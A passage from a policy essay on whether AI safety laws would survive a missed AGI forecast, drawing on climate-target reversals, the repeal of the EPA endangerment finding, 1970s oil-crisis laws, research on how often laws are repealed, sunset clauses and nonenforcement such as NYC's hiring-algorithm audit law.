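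The record of 48 failures and no successes is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it appears, partly because some of them were setting deadlines for action. In 2009, for example, Prince Charles said that the world had 96 months to avert irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse. When that deadline passed in 2017, nobody could show whether he had been right or wrong. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people can observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail, so forecasters have no successes to earn trust with. They advise forecasters to make smaller, shorter-term predictions first and let people check them. Kokotajlo and Lifland did something similar when they graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*.

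*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and Geden, 2019) argues that the IPCC's 2018 report enabled politicians and activists to present climate action as having a fixed deadline, and that the IPCC should publicly challenge that deadline's credibility. When such a date passes and life continues much as before, some people may decide that the alarm was false and others that it is too late to act. The tornado studies give only mixed support to the first concern and did not test the second.

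Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline*, replied that social movements and UN negotiators already organise their work around a temperature target. He has a point, because a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, and dividing that budget by yearly emissions gives a date, whether or not campaigners name it. AGI forecasts have no equivalent of the carbon budget, so an AI campaigner gives up less by leaving the date out.

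### Lists of failed predictions

In September 2019, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, published a list of about 30 failed environmental predictions. Myron Ebell, who ran the institute's energy and environment centre, compiled it with Steven Milloy. The Washington Times (2019) quoted their main claim, that "none of the apocalyptic predictions with due dates as of today have come true". The list came out in the same week that the activist Greta Thunberg appeared before a congressional committee. In *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions*, the Washington Free Beacon used it to accuse leading Democrats of panicking.

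In *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, the economist Walter Williams (2019) used the list to argue about policy. He asked readers how many government restrictions and taxes they would have demanded at the time to avoid each predicted calamity. The question has much less force against a policy that also cleans the air or saves fuel.

The list mixes very different claims. It includes Ehrlich's famines and the new ice age that some writers feared in the 1970s, but current climate laws aren't meant to prevent either. It also includes a prediction that New York's West Side Highway would be under water by 2019. This comes from a 2001 interview in which the journalist Bob Reiss recalled asking the climate scientist James Hansen in the late 1980s what would change outside his office in 20 years. In Reiss's book, the question was about 40 years, and Reiss later confirmed that he had also asked Hansen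 to assume that carbon dioxide would double. Forty years from 1988 is 2028, and carbon dioxide is still only about 50 percent above its pre-industrial level, so Hansen's prediction had not failed by 2019, though it may well turn out to be wrong.

Opponents have made this kind of argument to lawmakers for decades. Ronald Bailey, a CEI adjunct scholar whose 1993 book was about "false prophets of ecological apocalypse", submitted testimony to a House subcommittee hearing on science and public policy (Bailey, 2004). Lomborg (2025) recalled that Maurice Strong, who chaired the UN's 1972 environment summit, gave the world ten years to avoid catastrophe. Lomborg was glad that people ignored Strong's advice to end destructive economic growth, because growth has since lifted billions out of extreme poverty.

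Someone could easily compile a similar list of missed AI predictions in January 2028. It would probably mix company boasts with safety warnings, as Ebell and Milloy's list mixed predictions of an ice age with predictions of global warming.

### Scotland drops its 2030 target

The Climate Change Committee, the official adviser to governments in the United Kingdom, had recommended that Scotland cut emissions by 70 percent by 2030, but the Scottish Parliament chose 75 percent. By 2021, emissions were about 50 percent below their 1990 level, a fall of roughly 1.6 percentage points a year. To reach 75 percent, they would have had to fall by about 2.8 points a year until 2030. Scotland had already made some of the easiest cuts, such as closing its last coal power station in 2016.

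In March 2024, the committee concluded that the target was no longer credible. By then, Scotland had missed eight of its last 12 annual targets. On 18 April, Màiri McAllan, the minister responsible, accepted the committee's judgment and announced that the Scottish government would change the law. She partly blamed the British government for cutting Scotland's budget and weakening its own climate policies. She did not claim that climate change was less dangerous than scientists had forecast.

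The act required ministers to publish a plan for meeting its targets, but they could not honestly have published one that met the target of a 75 percent cut. In November 2024, the Scottish Parliament replaced the annual and interim targets with five-year carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over each period. The first budget, for 2026 to 2030, requires emissions to average 57 percent below their 1990 level. The change diluted the law, since the new requirement is much weaker than a 75 percent cut, but the law still binds ministers and the 2045 date is unchanged.

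Dropping the target also hurt the government. It angered the Scottish Greens, who shared power with the Scottish National Party, and they planned a vote on whether to stay. First Minister Humza Yousaf ended the partnership before the vote, then resigned on 29 April when he looked likely to lose a confidence vote. The Greens had other grievances, including a pause in the prescription of puberty blockers, but some people evidently still cared about climate policy after the target was missed.

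### The Conservatives turn against their own consensus

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 was a model for Scotland's law. A handful of MPs voted against it, and in 2019 a Conservative government strengthened its 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, though the financial crisis and the pandemic helped. Badenoch said that climate change was real, but complained that the act had raised costs and done nothing to reduce global emissions. In March of that year, she had argued that Britain could not reach net zero by 2050 without a serious fall in living standards. That claim is also a forecast, and nobody will be able to check it for decades.

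Her party was in opposition, so the pledge did not change the law. But it shows that meeting every deadline so far is not enough to protect a law, because a party can still decide that meeting the next one will cost too much.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The American case comes closest to testing whether a failed forecast can bring down a law. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The agency must therefore forecast harm, but it need not say when the harm will occur. In December 2009, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases met this condition. Lisa Jackson, then head of the agency, called them "a serious problem now and for future generations", according to Carbon Brief's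 *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action*. All federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles depended on this endangerment finding. An appeals court upheld it in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, ESG Dive reports.

The Trump administration announced its plan to withdraw the finding in July 2025 (Eos, 2025). One of its arguments at that stage was that the forecast had failed. The EPA's announcement (2025) cited updated data that it said challenged the assumptions of 2009, and the proposal called the finding "unduly pessimistic" (National Law Review). The agency also claimed that extreme weather events had "not demonstrably increased relative to historical highs", which E&E News quoted and disputed. It relied partly on a report by five critics of mainstream climate science whom the Department of Energy had chosen.

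By the time the EPA finished the repeal in February 2026, it had dropped that argument. In the final rule, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency gives three other reasons:

- The Clean Air Act does not cover the problem. The EPA now reads "air pollution" in this part of the act as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also says that the agency may not find a danger first and leave the standards for later, as it did in 2009.
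- Congress never clearly gave the EPA this power. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide an issue of vast economic and political importance.
- The standards are futile. By the EPA's estimate, eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from every American car and truck would reduce warming by about 0.013°C by 2050 and 0.037°C by 2100. The standards would achieve roughly half of that.

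The futility argument relies on conventional climate models, which the EPA says it is treating as valid for the purposes of the rule. Someone who believed the models had failed would be unlikely to argue this way. The argument is weak because nearly any emitter could make it. In 2009, the EPA estimated that American vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If the world's emissions came from 23 sources of that size, each could call its own cuts futile, and none would cut anything. The agency foresaw this problem at the time and wrote that all contributors must "do their part".

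One trace of the failed-forecast argument remains in the rule's introduction, where the agency writes that greenhouse gas concentrations have continued to rise without causing "the degree of adverse impacts" that it anticipated in 2009. In a footnote to the same sentence, the agency states that the repeal does not rely on any new finding about climate change.

Critics doubt that the repeal has stopped relying on science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that the agency disguised scientific claims as statutory ones to avoid proving them. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) also finds that the rule still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions have an insignificant effect. They are right that someone has to judge whether 0.037°C matters. But that dispute is about how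 much one country's vehicles contribute, and it would arise even if every forecast from 2009 had come true.

The administration most likely made the change because it expected to lose in court on the science. Eos relayed a January 2026 report that White House officials feared the proposal's scientific and economic analysis would not survive a legal challenge, although a spokeswoman said the administration was working "in lockstep". E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* reached a similar conclusion from the final text. On the day of the repeal, Trump still called climate change "a giant scam" and said the finding had "no basis in fact", according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. The official reasons therefore show which arguments his lawyers thought could win, but they do not establish what motivated him.

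The administration also emphasized cost. In a fact sheet, the EPA claimed that the repeal would save Americans over $1.3 trillion, and its head, Lee Zeldin, had accused earlier administrations of being willing to "bankrupt the country" (OPB's *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*, 2026). In the rule itself, the EPA uses cost to support its claim that the standards are unreasonable, but says cost played no part in its reading of what the act allows.

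Myron Ebell, who had compiled the list of failed predictions and led Trump's EPA transition team in 2016, told OPB that the repeal was the administration's most important step so far toward "energy and economic sanity". His former institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), began its formal comment on the proposal with the limits of the Clean Air Act and left climate science until the end, even though it was the group most likely to ask for a repeal because of failed predictions.

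A withdrawal on legal grounds may also last longer than one on scientific grounds. If the EPA had withdrawn the finding because of new data, a later administration could have restored it with newer data. But if the courts agree that the act never allowed such standards, only Congress can bring them back. Opponents of the withdrawal have sued, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

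### A date in the law or a date in the campaign

The official reasons for the Scottish, British and American changes do not include any campaigner's failed prediction. Gore's prediction about ice and the "12 years" claim appeared in speeches and newspaper columns. They may have helped elect politicians who dislike climate laws, but those politicians still had to justify the changes on other grounds, and cost and legal authority were more useful for that. This is mildly encouraging for the durability of laws like California's SB 53, which contain no date for AGI.

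Scotland's experience shows the risk of writing dates into a law. Ministers could have ignored a campaigner's deadline, but they could not ignore the 2030 target because the act required them to plan for it. Scotland changed the law in 2024, six years early, because it was already clear that the country would miss the target. Illinois legislators may likewise postpone the audit requirement during 2027 if the state or the auditors are plainly not ready for January 2028, whatever has happened to AGI by then. But the 2030 target also showed how far behind Scotland was, which is a reason to accept the risk when the date is a deadline for action.

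A date by which an event is predicted to happen has no such advantage. None of the three climate laws included a year by which disaster would strike, so none of them shows directly what would happen to an AI law with "AGI by the end of 2027" in its findings. But the endangerment finding suggests that a dated forecast would be easier to attack. To attack an undated one, the EPA needed a disputed scientific report, and it dropped that attack before reaching court. If the finding had predicted a specific harm by 2025 and the harm hadn't occurred, the agency could have simply pointed to the missed date.

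The EPA's standards were also vulnerable to repeal for a reason unrelated to forecasts. They were based on a general law that Congress wrote decades before most politicians had heard of global warming, so the agency's new leaders could argue that the law did not cover it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act explicitly name frontier models, which makes that argument much harder. The Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so a company could have challenged the rule in much the same way even if Biden's successor had kept it.

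## Which laws outlive the emergency that produced them

Scotland's target and the American endangerment finding are single cases, which can be picked to suit an argument. Several political scientists have tracked hundreds or thousands of American laws and programmes over time. Their work gives a base rate for how likely a law is to end in a given year, whether or not any forecast behind it came true.

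### How often laws die

"After Enactment", a 2010 article by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies why reforms last, summarised the results on a Niskanen Center podcast. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of dying or changing substantially, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent had died within 20 years. Programmes that survived the first decade were much more likely to continue unaltered. The article also found that a programme was in more danger when the party that had created it lost seats in Congress.

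Congress rarely repeals major laws. Jordan Ragusa published a study of these repeals in 2010, then built a longer record with Nathaniel Birkhead from old newspapers and reference books. Their article *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or between one and two per two-year Congress. They used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of repeal changes with a law's age and with political conditions. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live with a disease.

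Party politics had the largest effect on whether Congress repealed laws, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). Congress was most likely to repeal laws when a united party had just won power after years in the minority. When Republicans took Congress in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent. Greater unity made no difference if the majority had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years. Congress was also more likely to repeal tax laws, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

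Ragusa adds in *Undoing Past Policies* that the risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years and then drops sharply. He and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix policies that have gone wrong. If that is right, a missed AGI date would seldom get a law repealed by itself, although a new majority that already wanted repeal could cite it. The timing is still bad for AI safety laws, because the date will pass in the decade when repeal is most likely. In January 2028, California's law will be two years old and New York's will have been in effect for one.

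Amendment is more common than repeal and can do as much damage. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied how long significant federal laws kept their original terms and found that laws passed by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer than those passed by diverse ones. Congress was also more likely to amend long, complex laws and laws that had passed by narrow margins, as *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* (Nyhan, 2009) reports.

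It is less clear that bipartisan support protects a law. Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party voted for than one backed by half of each party. But when Charles Shipan checked his data on amendments at Nyhan's request, the number of minority-party votes against a law had no statistically significant effect. Having both Republican and Democratic sponsors might therefore protect the FRONTIER Act more from repeal than from being weakened by amendment.

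There is better evidence that haste makes laws less durable. In *The roots of legislative durability*, Whyman (2016) recorded the lifespan of all 268,935 provisions that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012. Congress had deliberated at length on the most durable ones, sent them through several committees, and voted on them before the last moments of a session. Members had usually dealt with the subject before. An AI law rushed through after a frightening incident would have few of these advantages. But legislators may deliberate longest over laws they already expect to keep, so slowing a bill down may not by itself make it last.

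None of these studies can easily be used to estimate what would have happened if a law had never passed. Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* comes closer by comparing more than 800 American state policies that voters have narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Chance largely decides very close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed, so a narrow win raised a policy's chance of being in place by about 40 percentage points.

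His explanation is that people stop thinking about a policy after the vote. Policies that got more news coverage before the election, or directly affected more people, were somewhat less durable. This gives supporters of AI laws reason to worry, because few subjects get as much coverage as AI, and new models and hacking attacks keep reviving the debate.

### What makes a law hard to undo

A repeal, like a new law, has to pass the House and the Senate and get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Ragusa argues that a repeal is harder to pass because the sponsor of a new bill can add things that wavering members want, whereas the sponsor of a straight repeal can offer them only the old policy. The party that passed the law also has a reputation to defend. In Ragusa's comparison of five types of bill over 60 years, repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

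In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik follows major American reforms after their enactment and argues that they last when they create groups with a stake in keeping them. A law is most likely to fail when it spreads its benefits thinly over the public and imposes large, immediate costs on a few, and audit requirements for frontier models fit that description closely.

Even a popular kind of programme can be repealed if its costs arrive before its benefits. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover catastrophic medical costs. The IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts Patashnik's explanation that older people had to pay new premiums at once for benefits they would receive later. They protested, and Congress repealed the act the following year. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* offers this as an exception to Ragusa's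 rules because the repeal wasn't the work of a newly powerful party.

Companies can also come to defend a law they have spent money to comply with. After Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, and the board that had set fares shut down. Anyone who wanted to restore the old system would have had to undo those investments and recreate the board. The procurement reforms of the 1990s had less success. Kelman (2008), who had led them, accepts in *How to sustain reforms* that they created some new supporters, including technology companies that had not sold to the government before. But the older interest groups survived, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from letting officials take risks.

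Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies build their own support over time, which contradicts part of this account. Both could be right about different laws. Most state policies are obscure enough for people to forget, but powerful companies won't forget a law that costs them money every year, and such a law may need defenders of its own.

Organised beneficiaries do not always protect a law's benefits. After the 2024 election, Ragusa thought two of President Biden's laws, which subsidised clean energy and semiconductor factories, had a good chance of surviving because companies in Republican districts received the money. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy credits prematurely. In July 2025, Congress ended many of those credits early but made the tax credit for chip factories more generous.

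### Six laws for a country running out of oil

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut exports to the United States over its support for Israel, and within months the world price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Natural gas was also scarce in the United States, partly because federal price controls gave companies little reason to drill for more. In April 1977, President Jimmy Carter told the country that its oil and gas were running out. He warned that by the early 1980s, without profound changes, the world would demand more oil than it could produce.

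By the early 1980s the world had too much oil. High prices had led people to use less and companies to drill more, and the price fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to about $14 in 1986. By then Congress had passed at least six important measures that relied on a forecast of scarcity. They make a useful comparison because that forecast failed for all of them at once.

Congress set up the **Synthetic Fuels Corporation** (1980–1986) to finance plants that would make oil and gas from coal, shale and tar sands. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Rothberg 1983), called the national effort the largest ever to increase production of such fuels. The target was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. The plants made financial sense only if oil stayed expensive. *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, reports that when prices softened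 in mid-1982, companies abandoned projects to limit their losses, which left the corporation with almost nothing to finance. A 1984 plant in California was an exception.

Opponents of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation did use the failed forecast against it. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (Copulos, 1985) said the programme had seemed urgent because world oil supplies were assumed to be in imminent danger of running out, an assumption that had proved wrong. It added that people now widely saw the corporation as "an agency without a mission". The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the oil glut had led opponents to question whether the country needed a large synthetic fuels programme, although a bill to close the corporation also cited its administrative costs and slow progress. Congress ended the corporation by an act of 7 April 1986.

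**The Fuel Use Act (1978–1987).** U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-620* (1978) barred new power plants and large industrial boilers from using oil or natural gas as their main fuel, with exemptions. It also required existing power plants to stop burning gas by 1990, but Congress dropped that rule in 1981, less than three years after passing it. Once gas became plentiful, the remaining bans forced companies to choose coal even where gas was cheaper. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978 amendments* (1987) argued that repeal would cut regulatory costs and let consumers choose the cheapest fuel. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-42* (1987) removed the bans on 21 May. The act is still on the books, but its most important duties are gone, leaving a mild requirement that new plants intended to run around the clock be capable of switching to coal or another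 alternative fuel.

**The 55 mph speed limit (1974–1995).** Congress adopted the limit as a temporary way to save fuel and threatened to withhold highway money from any state that allowed faster driving. It made the limit permanent a year later, after road deaths had fallen from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. People had also driven less, but a National Research Council committee estimated in 1984 that the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year. Supporters could therefore defend a fuel law as a safety law, but many drivers ignored it. In April 1987, Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and the new Republican majority abolished the national limit in 1995. Ragusa lists this among the major repeals of that period.

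The ban on exporting crude oil lasted 40 years (1975–2015), although the forecast behind it had failed within ten. It survived largely because it had little effect, since American oil output fell for most of the period, which left producers few reasons to sell abroad, and the president could grant exceptions. Then fracking nearly doubled output between 2008 and 2015. The ban now kept some American crude cheaper than foreign crude, which hurt producers and helped refiners, and each side lobbied Congress. President Obama opposed a standalone bill to lift the ban, but in December 2015 he signed a spending package that lifted it and extended tax credits for wind and solar power.

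Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975. The government stores crude oil in salt caverns on the Gulf Coast and sells or lends it when supplies are disrupted. Presidents have used it during the 1991 Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. None of these uses depended on the world running out of oil. Taxpayers bear the cost, so no industry has much reason to fight the reserve. Congress has ordered sales from it to help pay for other things, which leaves less oil for emergencies, but has kept the programme.

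**Fuel-economy standards (since 1975).** Congress required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the average of the early 1970s. When petrol became cheap, Ford and General Motors asked for a lower figure. Chrysler objected because it had already spent heavily to comply and did not want its rivals excused. The government lowered the standard to 26 for 1986 and restored it to 27.5 in 1990. Supporters later defended the standards as a way to save drivers money and reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and Congress strengthened them in 2007.

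In July 2025, Congress left the fuel economy standards in place but cut the fine for missing them to zero. The fine had been $17 per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, so a company that sold 500,000 cars and fell two miles per gallon short would have owed $170 million (20 × $17 × 500,000). Congress made the change in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must keep to measures that affect federal money. A fine easily meets that condition, but the standard itself might not have. Congress could remove the fines from any AI law enforced through federal fines in the same way, even without the 60 Senate votes usually needed to repeal the law.

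### Why three died early

| Measure | Effect of cheap, plentiful fuel | Use apart from the forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Made its plants uneconomic | Little | Closed after 6 years |
| Fuel Use Act | Made its bans more costly | Some, for coal producers | Main bans repealed after 9 years |
| 55 mph limit | Weakened the reason to save fuel | Road safety | Relaxed after 13 years, repealed after 21 |
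| Crude export ban | Little until output rose after 2008 | Cheaper crude for refiners | Repealed after 40 years |
| Petroleum reserve | Made the need look less urgent | Wars, storms and other disruptions | Still exists |
| Fuel-economy standards | Made small cars harder to sell | Lower fuel bills, emissions | Still exist, without fines since 2025 |

The failed forecast hurt these laws. Between April 1986 and May 1987, just after oil prices collapsed, Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, relaxed the speed limit and repealed the main fuel bans. Democrats controlled both chambers when Congress passed the last two changes, and they had controlled the House for over 30 years. Ragusa's theory of newly powerful parties does not explain that timing well. Cheap fuel does, though the Reagan administration had wanted less energy regulation from the start.

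These cases therefore bode worse for AI laws than the population policies, which outlasted the predicted famines. In 1986, anyone who bought petrol could see that the forecast had failed, even if they didn't remember Carter's speech, and the Fuel Use Act cost companies money every time they chose coal over cheaper gas. By contrast, an uneventful 2028 would not by itself make model audits more expensive. It would reduce the benefit people expect from them, but an opponent would still have to persuade legislators that the audits were no longer worth the cost.

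The laws that survived had some use that did not depend on the world running out of oil. The speed limit had one too, but it did not last because it irritated millions of drivers every day. Laws also lasted longer if they inconvenienced few people. The export ban had a weak justification but lasted 40 years because, for most of that time, it stopped few people from doing anything they wanted to do. Six laws are too few to separate these influences properly, but someone who knew in 1980 only what each law required, and that oil would soon be cheap, could have made a decent guess at which would end first.

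### Laws that end unless legislators renew them

A sunset clause shifts the advantage from a law's supporters to its opponents. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 percent chance of wanting to keep an audit law, and that they decide independently. If the law is permanent, it ends only if all three want it gone, a probability of about 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If it is about to expire, it survives only if all three want to keep it, a probability of about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice the gap is usually smaller, because politicians bargain and follow their parties.

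Each renewal vote also adds to the risk that a law will lapse. A law that must be renewed every four years, with a 90 percent chance each time, has only a 59 percent chance of passing all five votes in 20 years. In the data from Berry and his colleagues, about 85 percent of federal programmes still existed at that age.

The surveillance powers in the Patriot Act show how long an emergency measure can last even with a sunset. Congress passed the act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, it made 14 of them permanent. Of the other two, one allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let investigators obtain business records. Congress kept renewing both, along with a related power it had added in 2004.

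In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Two years later, the powers were due to expire again. They lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in an act that ended the bulk collection. Supporters of civil liberties might not have won this reform if the powers had been permanent, because the intelligence agencies would not have needed a new law by a fixed date.

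The three powers expired for good on 15 March 2020, though Congress had not concluded that the threat of terrorism was over. Both chambers had passed versions of a renewal but never agreed on a final text. President Trump, angry about the surveillance of a former campaign adviser under other powers, threatened a veto, and many House members wanted stronger privacy protections. Investigators could still use the expired powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

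The federal chemical-security programme lapsed even though almost everyone involved supported it. Congress created it in 2006 to stop terrorists from stealing or attacking dangerous chemicals. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses and adopt security plans, and the government inspected the sites and checked workers' names against its list of suspected terrorists. The authority was temporary, and Congress extended it repeatedly. In July 2023, the House voted 409–1 for another extension. The Senate was about to leave for its summer recess and needed unanimous consent to pass the bill in time, but Rand Paul objected, and the programme ended on 28 July.

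The main chemical industry association had wanted the programme to continue. Companies had spent money on fences, cameras and staff, and many preferred one federal programme to a mixture of other rules. Beneficiaries with sunk investments like these might well have defeated a repeal, but they could not force the Senate to hold a vote, and Congress had still not restored the programme two years later. The danger remained, since the same chemicals were still at the same sites.

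A sunset works better when legislators know roughly when the danger will end, as they did with the Y2K Act. It can also suit a programme whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal. Patashnik cites temporary dental benefits for older Americans, which he thinks even a hostile Congress would find hard to take away. Where the beneficiaries are scattered or poorly organised, he recommends making the programme as permanent as possible, or at least giving it ten years. By that advice, the seven-year limit in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill is too short. The renewal vote would come within the first decade, when programmes are vulnerable, and few voters would know they benefited from the tests.

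### What to expect for four kinds of AI measure

An annual audit of frontier models is more likely to be weakened than repealed. It has the concentrated costs and scattered benefits that Patashnik warns about, but auditors will want to keep the work, and a company that has built a compliance team may resent seeing its competitors excused, as Chrysler did. Neither group will be strong until audits have begun, so Illinois's requirement is most exposed before its first audits in 2028. If it survives several rounds, the greater danger will probably be a weaker standard or smaller fines.

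A duty to report incidents should last longer. It imposes little burden in a year with few incidents, as the export ban did when American output was falling, and it is useful whenever an AI system causes trouble, as the petroleum reserve is in a war. Both points hold even if a forecast of AGI fails. The duty could still become useless without any change to the law if nobody reads the reports companies send.

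A new AI agency may disappear while much of its work continues. David Lewis, a political scientist, found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. Other bodies usually took over their functions, as when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and moved its remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Testing models for hacking ability could move to a security agency in the same way. An office created only to prepare for AGI would have less work to hand over, and could be shut down outright, as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation was.

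In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Daniel Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians usually learn about an agency before they close it, so the risk of closure rises at first and falls later. One uneventful year would probably do less harm to an AI agency than several years with nothing to do.

A ban's chances of lasting depend on whether it stops anyone from doing something profitable. Sanders's data center moratorium would do so from the day it passed and would cost companies more as demand for AI grew. The Fuel Use Act's bans on new plants lasted less than nine years under similar pressure, although they had no expiry date and allowed many exemptions. Lost income would be a strong enough motive to oppose the moratorium, though a missed AGI forecast would also give opponents a good argument.

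A ban that covered only superintelligence could last for decades if nobody knew how to build it. The ban would cost companies little, and legislators would have little reason to spend time repealing it. If a company then found that it could build superintelligence and expected to earn trillions of dollars from it, the ban would face its strongest opposition just as it began to have an effect. Similarly, Congress lifted the ban on crude oil exports within about seven years of American companies having more oil to sell.

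## How laws lapse through fading attention and nonenforcement

Studies of repeals and amendments don't count laws that officials stop applying or never begin to apply. One common explanation for nonenforcement is that the public loses interest in the problem, so officials have little reason to spend money on it or offend companies over it.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave this explanation its best-known form. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that the American public rarely stays focused on any domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reproduces his description of its five stages:

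1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored. By then, another issue is usually entering its second stage.
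5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. These problems generally harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves.

Frontier AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have suffered from its failures so far and many benefit from its products. It doesn't fit the third, because hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company makes an exciting story. But annual audit reports are dull, so people may stay interested in AI for years and still forget the office that is supposed to read them.

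Downs was fairly optimistic about what happens after interest fades. He wrote that the institutions and programmes created at the peak "almost always persist" and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. It was a poor example, because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, survived in other departments. This matches Lewis's finding that agencies often close while other bodies take over their work.

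*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's issue-attention model on the structure of the federal government. It counted 2,071 times that the government created, replaced or closed an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had one decade of unusually intense activity, such as the 1940s for defence and the 1970s for the environment. In the areas where activity before and after the peak could be compared, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards, as Downs would have expected. The federal government as a whole also grew over those decades, which may explain some of the difference.

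Much of the later activity consisted of replacing organisations that the government had set up in a hurry. In commerce policy, replacements made up 38 percent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks in government activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the next decade.

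The model works less well where events or party politics drive attention. Peters and Hogwood point out that public boredom could not make the Second World War fade away. A new president can also restart a cycle or cut back what an earlier president built. Activity can disappear altogether, as in public works, where more than half of the changes came in the 1930s and none in the 1970s. Their data also can't show whether a surviving office did any work.

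### How officials leave a law unenforced

Suppose the legislature provides no money to enforce the Model Audit Act, so the attorney general gives the work to a lawyer who already has a full caseload. The act requires the attorney general to define an adequate audit, but nobody has time to write the rules. Companies can then say they don't know what the law requires, and the attorney general will hesitate to sue them over a standard she hasn't set.

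Illinois already has a similar gap. Since 1 January 2026, the state has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, but it left the timing and content of the notice to a state department. In June, the department still had only draft rules, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

Even with rules, the attorney general can't act on breaches she doesn't know about. If a developer skips a test, only its staff may know. She could demand documents, but she would need more lawyers and some idea of what to ask for. If she waits for complaints, she will get few, because people outside the company can't see that a test was skipped. And if the act lets nobody else sue, it goes unenforced until she acts. No one in this story decided to abandon the Model Audit Act, and each official could give a respectable reason for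 doing little.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example for AI. The city council passed it in 2021 in response to software that employers were already using to screen job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, postponed enforcement twice while it wrote the rules, and began in July 2023.

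That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and that only 11 employers had published both.

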